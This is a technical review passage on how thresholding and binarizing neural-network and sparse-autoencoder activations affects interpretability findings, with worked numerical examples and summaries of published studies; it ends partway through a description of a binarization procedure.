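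Ablation results also vary with the model and the test. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, set LAPE's neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and found almost no change on multiple-choice tests. Vietnamese accuracy rose from 37% to 38% after they zeroed the Vietnamese neurons. When they chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, Vietnamese accuracy fell to 22%, but English accuracy also fell, from 46% to 35%. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models and located language-specific neurons, but the asymmetry between languages reversed when they ranked neurons by a different measure of importance.

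Many of these neurons may respond to a script more than to a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied LAPE to the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. The two selections usually shared less than 30% of their combined neurons, whereas shuffling the word order changed the selection much less. The cutoffs probably exaggerate the difference here too, since selections based on two scores with a correlation of 0.95 would share only about half of their combined neurons.

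The number of neurons per language depends on which other languages the researchers include. The overlap method finds only 27 neurons specific to Chinese, and patching them has almost no effect. Another 232 neurons separate Chinese and Japanese together from the other five languages, and patching those raises the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Without Japanese in the study, and with the same threshold, nearly all of these 232 would have counted as Chinese neurons. LAPE's counts also vary. It assigned 822 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to French in the seven-language study, but 269 when Gurgurov and colleagues used 21 languages and a different corpus, with the same 1% cut.

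The percentile matters just as much. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds and selects the same number of neurons for every language. Gurgurov and colleagues found that loosening the cutoff from 1% to 5% increased the number of French neurons from 269 to 1,786. The overlap method has no obvious cutoff either. In SmolLM3-3B, loosening it from 1.5% to 5% increased the number of selected neurons, including multi-language ones, from 3,885 to 12,444. Selectivity fell by about half but remained more than eight times LAPE's, which suggests that neurons differ in language specificity by degree and that there is no single correct number to select.

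## When a sparse autoencoder feature counts as active

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* extended LAPE from neurons to SAE features and still counted any output above zero as active. An SAE feature outputs exactly zero on most tokens because the encoder, the half of the SAE that computes the features, calculates a graded value for every feature on every token and then sets most of the values to zero. SAEs differ in how they do this, so "active" can mean different things in different studies, even though zero looks like a safer boundary here than it was for Llama's neurons.

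### Four encoder rules

For each feature, the encoder multiplies the model's internal activations x by learned weights w and adds a bias b, which gives a = w·x + b. Four common rules turn a into the feature's activation z:

- ReLU: z = max(0, a). The feature is active when w·x exceeds −b, so the bias acts as a learned cut.
- TopK: z = max(0, a) if a is among the k largest values on that token, and 0 otherwise.
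- BatchTopK: z = max(0, a) if a is among the k × B largest values in a batch of B tokens, and 0 otherwise. Some tokens therefore get more than k active features and others fewer. After training, researchers usually replace the comparison within the batch with a fixed cut.
- JumpReLU: z = a × H(a − θ), where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and θ is a cut that the SAE learns for each feature.

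Suppose an SAE has three features, for snow, dogs and sleds, and we run it on two tokens with k = 2 and θ = 1.

| Rule | Token A: snow | Token A: dogs | Token A: sleds | Token B: snow | Token B: dogs | Token B: sleds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the rule | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| TopK | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
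| JumpReLU | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The encoder gives the snow feature the same value on tokens A and B. TopK still sets it to zero on token B, because the values for dogs and sleds are higher there. Someone who saw only which features were active would conclude that token B carried no information about snow. BatchTopK sets the dog feature to zero on token A because of values on a different token.

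ReLU and JumpReLU apply a separate threshold to each feature, so this can't happen directly, but training can produce something similar. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a known problem called absorption, in which training leaves a general feature such as "math" inactive whenever a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Training rewards this because it means one fewer active feature.

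The rule also affects how much of a correlation a researcher loses by binarizing. Suppose that on the 1% of tokens where a feature is active, w·x exceeds the cut by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A ReLU feature outputs only this excess, while a JumpReLU feature with a cut of 1 outputs the excess plus 1, which doubles the mean and leaves the spread unchanged. As in the first section, binarizing keeps 0.71 of a correlation for the ReLU feature and 0.89 for the JumpReLU feature.

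### From outputs to firings

Researchers also add their own thresholds. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three ReLU SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They called a feature dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that standard, 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features and 65% in the one with 34 million. A feature that fires on one token in 10 million on average would have a 37% chance of not firing in such a sample, so some of the "dead" features may just be rare.

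Passage length also affects how often a feature counts as active. If a feature fires by accident on 1% of tokens, independently, it will fire at least once in 72% of 128-token passages. A feature that looks selective when researchers count tokens can therefore look active in most passages.

The choice of threshold can also decide whether a method seems to work. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Qwen3.6-27B. When they gave it SAE features, batches of eight texts made the target feature fire 89% of the time. The batches exceeded the feature's highest activation in a corpus 30% of the time.

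### One feature, two purities

Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens. A feature fires on 90% of these tokens with a strength of 5, and on 1% of the other tokens with a strength of 1. Correct firings then make up 0.90% of all tokens and wrong ones 0.99%. Counted by firings, the feature's purity (the share of its activity that falls on the concept) is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%.

Weighting each firing by its strength gives

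(0.90 × 5) / (0.90 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 82%.

Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen firing is about the concept, which matters to someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm. The second is closer to measuring the feature's effect on the rest of the model, if the effect of a firing is proportional to its strength.

Purity also depends on how common the concept is. If the concept were present on 0.1% of tokens and the feature behaved the same way otherwise, its purity would be 8% by count and 31% by activation. Features for rare concepts will therefore look impure at a threshold of zero even when they detect them reliably.

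If every correct firing had a strength of 5 and every wrong one a strength of 1, any cut between 1 and 5 would separate them. Real activations vary, so this example now assumes that the correct firings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the wrong ones an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The averages stay the same, and so do the purities at a cut of zero. Recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature fires.

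| Cut | Firing frequency | Purity by count | Purity by activation | Recall | Correlation of firings with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89% | 48% | 82% | 90% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.26% | 71% | 86% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.01% | 87% | 92% | 88% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87% | 94% | 96% | 82% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.46% | 99% | 99% | 45% | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.08% | 99% | 99% | 8% | 0.28 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 removes almost half of the firings but lowers recall by only two points. Above 3, purity barely rises and recall falls quickly. If a study reports only purity, its results will always seem to improve as the threshold rises, at least over this range, even when the feature no longer detects most of the concept.

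The graded activation has a correlation of 0.87 with the concept. Binarizing it at a threshold of zero lowers the correlation to 0.65, while a threshold of 2 or 3 does not lower it. The loss in this example therefore comes from the convention of counting every activation above zero as active.

### What weak activations respond to

Anthropic's interpretability team studied this question in 2023 in a small one-layer language model. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were in Arabic script, but the share ranged from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5. For many features, the team also divided the activation range into 11 equal intervals and had an annotator judge how well each interval fitted the proposed interpretation. Stronger intervals fitted better than weaker ones.

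Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose four features with straightforward interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and sampled about 1,000 activations of each. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the interpretation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the text that activated a feature strongly matched its interpretation, and the ratings fell as activations weakened.

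They offer several possible explanations:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that a concept is present.
- The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. The bridge feature, for instance, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.
- The SAE may separate features imperfectly, or features that point in partly similar directions may interfere with one another.
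- The interpretation may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations.

In the first two cases, the weak activations carry graded information, and in the third they are mostly error. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because a landmark near the bridge and a random sentence can both receive a low score.

A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. In Anthropic's own ratings, text at the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. A "code error" feature used as an alarm would have the same problem, because it would go off constantly with a low threshold and miss real errors with a high one.

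In a comment on the post, one reader proposes weighting by activation instead, as in the 82% figure above. If 10% of the firings concern the bridge and are ten times as strong as the others, they account for 53% of the feature's total activation, so weighting could change the verdict considerably. Another suggestion in the comments is to ignore activations below about half of the maximum. A much larger share of the remaining firings would then concern the concept, but the maximum depends on how much text the researcher has searched. In the worked example, the highest activation in 10 million tokens would be about 12, and a threshold of 6 would keep only 23% of the concept's tokens.

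Templeton and colleagues also showed that the bridge feature affects what the model writes. When they fixed it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence about the direction the feature represents, but it doesn't help explain what the feature contributes at a tenth of its maximum, where it fires far more often.

### Inputs on which a feature should fire

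All these studies start from tokens on which the feature is active, so they measure purity. Measuring recall, which SAE researchers usually call sensitivity, is harder because it requires texts on which the feature should fire.

For each feature, Tian and colleagues give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and ask for ten similar ones, without showing the model any description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They apply this method to JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

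In an SAE with 1 million features, most of the tested features scored well on sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a feature fires. But of the 1,347 that an automated test rated easiest to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of that size, only about ten of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less, so chance can't explain the result. The new passages weren't bad imitations either. Human raters compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

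Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with 1 million. It was higher in SAEs that let more features be active per token, which would be expected if a stricter encoder cutoff lowers recall, as in the table above. However, these SAEs were trained separately, so they may differ in more than their cutoffs. The researchers also had to exclude 79% of features in the largest SAEs because the features were too rare or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The averages therefore describe the more common and simpler features.

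Anthropic researchers got a much less favourable result in July 2024 with a different test. They had a language model search 160,000 passages for clear discussions of topics such as neuroscience and transit infrastructure. The features named after those topics mostly did not fire anywhere in the passages it found. The two results are compatible because Tian and colleagues tested passages that resembled a feature's own examples, while the Anthropic test used everything that fitted a broad label. A feature can fire reliably on text like its examples and still cover only a small part of the topic it is named after.

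Neither test uses the strength of the response. A feature passes whether it fires at 0.1 or 10 on a new passage. Tian and colleagues suggest including strength in future work.

### Features that are active most of the time

Some features fire so often that knowing they fired provides little information. Researchers have often suspected that these dense features are by-products of SAE training, and a limit on firing frequency is an easy way to remove them.

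Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense SAE features are real. They removed the directions that dense features represent from a model's activations, then trained new SAEs on what remained. Few new dense features appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the model rather than the training method. Some dense features track a token's position in the text, and others relate to parts of speech or to the first letter of the model's output.

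They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because an SAE feature can't output negative values, but one feature can represent the positive side and the other the negative side. If the quantity is normally distributed and both features are thresholded at zero, binarizing them leaves only its sign, which is a median split and keeps 0.80 of any correlation. Here almost all the useful information is in the size of the activation, and excluding the pair for firing too often would lose the quantity entirely.

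### Classifying text from firings

The best evidence for binarizing SAE features comes from text classification. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma Scope SAEs to detect toxic messages, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and other kinds of text. Their method has three steps:

1. Add up each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text.
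2. Replace the sum with 1 if it is greater than 1, and with 0 otherwise.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from these ones and zeros.

They compared this with versions that kept the graded sums, and with versions that first kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token. Binarizing all the features did about as well as the best graded version, which kept the 50 strongest and was sometimes slightly better. Binarizing after selecting the strongest features could lower performance.

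One interpretation is that binarizing helps by removing weak activations but hurts by discarding the size of the strong ones. If a researcher has already removed the weak activations by keeping only the top 50, binarizing those 50 would only hurt.

Gallifant and colleagues also report F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, for toxicity detection in five languages. They compare their SAE features, which they binarized by default, with a classifier that used the model's graded internal activations directly.

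| Model and layer | Binarized SAE features | Graded model activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.768 | 0.768 |

On average, the classifier does as well with binarized SAE features as with the original activations, so the information lost in binarizing wasn't necessary to match them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binarizing, because it also replaces the raw activations with SAE features. Still, the result is strong for a method that keeps only one bit per feature for each text.

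The threshold applies to the sum of a feature's activations across tokens. A feature with an activation of 5 on one token passes, and so does one with 0.05 on each of 21 tokens. Longer texts will therefore tend to have more features marked as active. If toxic messages or attempts to bypass safeguards differ in length from ordinary messages, the classifier can use that difference. Some of the benefit of binarizing may also come from putting all features on the same scale, since a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights favours features with large values. A useful comparison would be to take the logarithm of each sum, which would reduce the differences in scale without a threshold.

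Counting firings also works for identifying a text's language. One classifier uses SAE features selected with LAPE, counts how often each language's features fire in a text, and chooses the language with the highest count. Its results were comparable to those of fastText, a standard tool for this task. Thresholding should do little harm here because language is nearly a yes-or-no property of a text, and errors can average out over many tokens.

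Binarizing activations is riskier when the number of active features is itself the result. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (Tang, Lagzian and colleagues, 2025) describes each image by which of 5,309 visual patterns are active, typically 15 to 30. Its measure of visual realism counts the active patterns for artistic style and visual artefacts. A photograph with a faint painterly texture can therefore get the same score as an obvious watercolour if both activate the same number of these patterns. Human raters agreed with 93% of the pattern labels, but they saw only images in which the pattern was active, so this figure measures precision, not recall.

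### Maps of features that fire together

Researchers sometimes find groups of related features by checking which ones fire together. The SAE study of languages plotted how often language-specific features fire on the same tokens, and found that features for the same language often do. It also reported moderate to high correlations between the activations of some of these features. The researchers took this as a reason to switch on several of a language's features at once when steering the model towards that language.

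The selection criteria for the features make much of this unavoidable. Every feature had to fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language and in at least 98% of that language's examples. Features that fire often will coincide often, even if they are unrelated. Suppose each language supplies the same number of tokens, and two French features fire independently on French tokens and never in the other 14 languages.

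| Share of French tokens on which each feature fires | French tokens on which both fire | Overlap (IoU) | Correlation of firings, all 15 languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 9% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Within French, the correlation is zero in every row. The overlap comes entirely from how often the features fire, and the correlation in the last column comes entirely from both being French features, which the researchers already knew when they selected them. The features the researchers found may still depend on each other within a language, but frequent co-occurrence alone is no evidence that they work together.

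Differences in firing frequency can also create groups that don't exist. Take four features that follow exactly the same graded quantity, such as how formal a text is, but have different cuts, so that they fire on 10%, 12%, 50% and 55% of tokens. Whenever a rarer one fires, all the more common ones fire too. The correlation between two such features, with frequencies p and q and p smaller than q, is

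√( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

This gives 0.90 between the two rare features and between the two common ones, but only 0.30 to 0.37 between a rare feature and a common one. A clustering program would probably separate the rare features from the common ones, although all four measure the same thing. Psychologists know this problem from tests with right-or-wrong questions, where easy and hard questions can seem to measure different abilities.

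A researcher can check for the first problem by shuffling each feature's firings among the tokens of one language and seeing whether the map changes. Shuffling keeps the frequencies but destroys any real connection between features. It doesn't help with the second problem, because the four features really are connected. The error there is in how the correlation varies with frequency, and checking the graded values from before the encoder's cutoff would reveal it.

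TopK SAEs also distort how often features appear together, because they limit how many can be active at once. The main SAEs in the language study allowed 32 active features per token in each layer, out of about 131,000. The effect of this limit is tiny when averaged over all pairs of features. But when two features often have values close to the cutoff, including one in the top 32 can exclude the other, so the two can seem negatively associated.

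### Interference or signal

Some cutoff in the encoder is hard to avoid, because an SAE has many more features than the model has dimensions. The features can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature slightly raises or lowers the values of many others. As a rough estimate of this interference, two random directions in d dimensions overlap by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If n features are active with equal strength, their combined interference on any other feature has a standard deviation of √(n/d) times that strength.

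Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the largest SAE that Tian and colleagues studied in detail has about 107 active features per token, so the interference would have a standard deviation of √(107/2,304), or 0.22 of a typical activation. Because it can affect a million features, the cut would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, or 0.8 of a typical activation, to keep false firings below real ones. A trained encoder can do better than this because its weights can cancel common interference, but the estimate is still a good reason to expect that many activations just above a low cut are noise.

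Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations not to mean much. They observed that setting activations below some threshold to zero can make features more specific without much increasing the SAE's reconstruction error, which measures how badly the SAE reproduces the model's activations. But the small increase in error is only weak evidence that the removed activations meant little, because reconstruction error depends on squared values. In the first version of the worked example, the weak firings are 52% of all firings but only 4% of the sum of squares, so removing them would hardly affect the error whether they were noise or not.

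The Arabic feature gives a reason to keep weak activations. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the feature's weakest activations but only 0.13% of all tokens, so even a barely active feature made Arabic script almost 200 times as likely. If these activations were pure interference, the share would be close to 0.13%. Weak activations of the transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are similar evidence. They include instructions about which holes to pass a part through, which fit the "transit infrastructure" label poorly but have an obvious connection with tunnels.

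The same feature can have both kinds of weak activation, and the proportion probably varies between features. A researcher worried about interference can discard the weakest activations without binarizing the rest. JumpReLU does this by setting values below its threshold to zero and leaving those above it unchanged.

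## Models whose activations are forced to be on or off

In most of the studies so far, researchers binarized recorded activations, while the network itself still computed with graded values. A more direct way to test whether the size of an activation matters is to let each unit pass on only one of two values as the network runs, and see how well the model still works.

The effect of binarizing activations depends on whether the network can adapt to it. If researchers binarize activations during training, the network can adapt by moving the thresholds or spreading one quantity over several units. The experiment then shows whether a network could do the task without graded activations. If they binarize the activations of a finished network and change nothing else, the experiment shows whether that particular network relies on the size of its activations. A network can do well when trained with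 binary activations and badly when binarized only after training, so success in the first experiment is no evidence that ordinary activations have two states.

Leblanc and Germain (2022), in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, proved a result that helps explain why adapting makes such a difference. They studied small networks that predict a number from tabular data, using units that output only −1 or +1. The cuts in the first layer divide the inputs into regions, and later layers cannot tell apart two inputs from the same region. The best they can do is predict the region's average, so

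mean squared error ≥ sum over regions of (share of examples in the region) × (variance of the true values in the region).

Suppose the true value is the amount of snow in a photograph, and all amounts from 0 to 100% are equally common. With n evenly spaced cuts, the bound is 1/(n + 1)² of the total variance.

| Binary units | Variance in snow they must miss | Photographs on which the most frequent unit fires |
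|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 75% |
| 9 | 1% | 90% |

A network that can use nine binary units for snow loses very little of the variance, while an already trained network with a single snow unit loses a quarter of it when that unit is binarized. In the nine-unit network, the unit with the lowest threshold has to fire on most photographs.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned language models to compute with on-or-off codes. A code is a learned vector of fixed size. At each chosen place in the network, a codebook compares the activation vector with every code, picks the k codes closest to it in direction, and replaces the vector with their sum. Each code is added in full or not at all, and the length of the original vector does not affect which codes are picked.

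Their largest model had 24 layers and 410 million parameters. They gave every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) a codebook and let it use eight codes at a time. They also trained a one-layer model on children's stories and a four-layer model on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. For each model, they compared training the whole network with training only the codebooks. The table gives next-token accuracy for the two text models and the share of valid moves between states for the state-machine model.

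| What they trained | Wikipedia text | Children's stories | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without codebooks | 50.5% | 59.3% | 96.8% |
| Network and codebooks | 46.2% | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| Codebooks only, to predict text or states | 31.2% | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| Codebooks only, to reproduce activations | 28.4% | 51.7% | 43.4% |

On Wikipedia text, codebooks lowered accuracy by about 4 points when the network could adapt and 19 when it could not. This is the clearest evidence that the two uses of binarizing give different results, although Tamkin and colleagues did not fully tune each version. A codebook also restricts each head to a few fixed directions, so the 19-point drop does not measure how much the original network relied on activation size.

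The codes were often easier to interpret than neurons. In the state machine model, codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97%. The best neuron for each code, with its threshold set to match the code's recall, had an average precision of 71%. But the researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning means they are interpreting a new network rather than the original one.

They share the concern that on-or-off codes may be poorly suited to graded qualities such as sentiment. They suggest that a network could activate several codes together or use different codes for different levels, as in the snow example. In the one-layer model, a few codes fired extremely often and many hardly ever did. This is weak evidence that some codes represented low levels of common qualities, because word frequencies are similarly uneven.

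### Binary sparse autoencoders

One reason for using codebooks was the worry that networks "smuggle" important information through weak activations. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, had the same worry about SAEs. Their example is a feature that fires on documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but on many kinds of text at weaker activations. They hoped to remove such mixed responses by making every active feature equally strong.

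Their binary SAE keeps the TopK rule and adds a step that replaces every positive value with 1:

reconstruction = W_dec × step(TopK(W_enc × x + b_enc)) + b_dec,

where x is the model's activation vector and the W's and b's are learned weights and biases. The language model stays frozen, so only the SAE can adapt to the cut.

A step function is difficult to train because it is flat on both sides of the jump, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the output unchanged and gives no direction for training. Quirke and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator. They compute the SAE's output with the real step, but calculate the weight updates using the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. The slope of a standard sigmoid σ(a) is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is 0.25 at a = 0 but only 0.02 at a = 4. Training therefore adjusts a feature most when its value is close to the jump.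 They used a sigmoid with a temperature of 2, which made training more stable.

They applied this to two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. Most of their results come from skip-transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a processing block's output from that block's input. A skip-transcoder also has a direct linear path from input to output, which can carry graded information even in the binary version.

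To score the features, they sampled 100 from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 read 40 passages that activated a feature, wrote an explanation, and then used it to distinguish 50 activating passages from 50 random non-activating ones. The activating passages came from the feature's whole activation range. They used detection and fuzzing, and reported the F1 score.

In the smaller model, the binary features' fuzzing scores matched or beat those of graded features in every layer and for every k tested. But the binary versions reconstructed activations less accurately, and the language model predicted text worse when the researchers substituted these reconstructions for the real values. Some binary features also fired very often. In layer 9, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, while no graded feature fired on more than 10%. These frequent features tended to have low scores,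 and when the researchers weighted each score by how often the feature fired, the graded features were slightly better overall. The researchers conclude that they cannot recommend binary features for most purposes.

The larger model gave a different result:

| F1 score in SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features equal | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, all features equal | 0.84 | 0.67 |
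| Fuzzing, weighted by firing | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by firing | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Here the binary features stayed ahead even after weighting. This was a single training run, so it can't overturn the results from the smaller model, which average three runs. But it does mean that the advantage of binary features doesn't always vanish. (A model that answered "yes" to every question would get an F1 score of 0.67 on this test, so the graded features' detection scores are very poor.)

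High scores can also overstate how well an explanation fits a feature. One binary feature had perfect scores for an explanation about the verb "search", but it did not fire on several uses of that word. The random non-activating passages were unlikely to include such cases. Top-and-random sampling has the same weakness.

### Where the frequent features come from

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but say they cannot prove, that the information in a graded feature's weak activations must be represented somewhere, and that binary training pushes it into very frequent, uninterpretable features. If so, mixed meanings may be impossible to remove from a network's activations, because removing them in one place makes them reappear in another.

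There are at least three other possible explanations. First, the frequent features may fire whenever a graded quantity passes a low threshold, like the snow unit that fires on 90% of photographs. They would then carry displaced information, as the researchers believe, but that information could have a single clear meaning that is hard to see from one feature at a time. Some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied in ordinary SAEs tracked a token's position in the text, which is a graded quantity. One could test this explanation by checking whether the tokens that activate a rarer feature are a subset of those that activate a more frequent one, and whether the two features' encoder weights point in the same direction.

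Second, a binary TopK SAE may need filler features that can be on for almost any token without doing harm. If a token needs only 20 features and k is 32, a graded SAE can give the other 12 tiny activations, but in a binary SAE, any of those 12 with a positive value contributes at full strength.

An ablation experiment gives some evidence against pure fillers. The researchers grouped a binary transcoder's features by fuzzing score, with about the same number of firings in each group, and zeroed one group at a time. The groups had similar effects on the model's loss, except for two with very high scores, which had larger effects. The least interpretable features therefore mattered about as much per firing as most others. But as with ResNet-50's channels, zeroing can exaggerate the effect of a feature that is nearly always on, so replacing its activation with the average would be a better test.

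Third, the problem may come from training. Many features in some of the SAEs and transcoders were dead, so the rest had to fire more often. With k active features per token and N live ones, the average live feature fires on k/N of tokens, so if nine in ten features die, the average frequency of the rest rises tenfold. Binary SAEs collapsed almost completely under Adam, the standard training algorithm, so the researchers used Signum instead. They also used Signum for both kinds of transcoder in the larger model, where binary features kept their advantage. The choice of algorithm could therefore account for some of the difference between the two models.

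The weighted scores are also less certain than they look. Suppose that 99 of the 100 sampled features in a layer each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and one fires on 50%. That feature gets 83% of the total weight. If its score is 0.50 and the others average 0.88, the weighted score is 0.56. Whether a sample includes such a feature is largely luck, so weighted scores based on 100 features can vary a lot. Detection is also a strange test for a feature that fires on half of all tokens, because almost every 256-token passage activates it, leaving hardly any non-activating passages for comparison. The researchers inspected one of these features and found no pattern, so its poor interpretability is probably not just a product of the test.

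### Sparse probing

Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to recognise a concept from a small number of features. They write that binary transcoders did worse than graded ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Their table of results for SmolLM2-135M does not support the first half of that statement:

| Layer | Graded | Binary | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
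|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Average | 67.3 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

Binary features led in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed little. Before fine-tuning, however, each of those leads was less than two standard errors, while graded features led in layer 0 by just over two. These results suggest that the two kinds were about equal before fine-tuning and that binary features were better in the later layers afterwards. This is consistent with what Gallifant and colleagues found when they used binarized SAE features to classify text, although they binarized the features after training.

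### The Binary Autoencoder

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a step at zero without TopK. To keep the features sparse, training adds a penalty for each feature proportional to −q log₂ q, where q is the share of examples in a batch on which the feature is on. A second penalty discourages features from varying together.

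They compared their autoencoder with several graded ones on five layers of Llama 3.2 models. Theirs had the most active features in four of the layers but never the best average interpretability score. In layer 11 of the 1B model, for example, it had 5,464 active features with an average score of 0.38, while a TopK SAE had 3,417 with an average score of 0.45.

Cho and colleagues argue that their method also finds complex features that are hard to put into words, and that these lower its average score. When they kept only its 3,500 best features in that layer, the average rose to 0.57, above every graded autoencoder. But they did not remove any features from the other autoencoders. Dropping only the features with a score of zero from the TopK SAE would leave 2,684 features with an average of 0.58. The binary autoencoder therefore has a real advantage in the number of good features, but their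 average quality is about the same. Some of the comparisons are also too easy. In layer 5, one of the graded autoencoders had only 17 active features out of 8,192, which suggests that its training failed.

Cho and colleagues also report that their method avoids dense features. This seems to contradict Quirke and colleagues, but the two studies measure activity differently. Because a binary feature has no strength, Cho and colleagues calculate one, log₂|h − q|, where h is 1 or 0 and q is now the feature's average over the whole dataset. They count a feature as active on a token if this value is among the ten highest. A feature that is on 90% of the time gets −3.3 when it is on and −0.15 when it is off, so it is likely to count as active only when it is off. This measure would hide most features that are nearly always on. The training penalty does not prevent such features, since it is lower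 for a feature that is on 90% of the time (0.14) than for one that is on 10% of the time (0.33).

A further experiment restored some of the gradation by treating several binary outputs as the digits of one binary number. Two bits give four levels, and four give sixteen.

| Levels per feature | Reconstruction loss (thousandths) | Active features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 5,464 | 0.36 |
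| 4 | 7.7 | 4,195 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 3,023 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 2,841 | 0.38 |

Going from two levels to sixteen reduced the loss by 40%, and three-quarters of that reduction came from the first extra bit. So the size of an activation carries useful information, but a rough measure of it may be enough for most purposes. Part of the gain may come from the additional encoder weights that an autoencoder has when it uses more bits per feature. The extra levels did not make features less interpretable, which gives little support to the idea that gradation makes features hard to understand.

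The number of active features fell by almost half. The researchers think a binary autoencoder splits continuous attributes, such as colour, into several on-or-off features, and that the extra levels merge them again. If this is right, the binary method's feature count is larger partly because it counts one graded quantity several times.

### A step function at every node

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a network that had learned with graded activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it easier to trace what it does. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they removed as many nodes (single neurons or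 channels) as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15. The remaining nodes form the task's circuit. A loss of 0.15 means that the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

They then binarized every node in the circuit:

1. Find the node's lowest and highest activations, and consider cuts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way between them.
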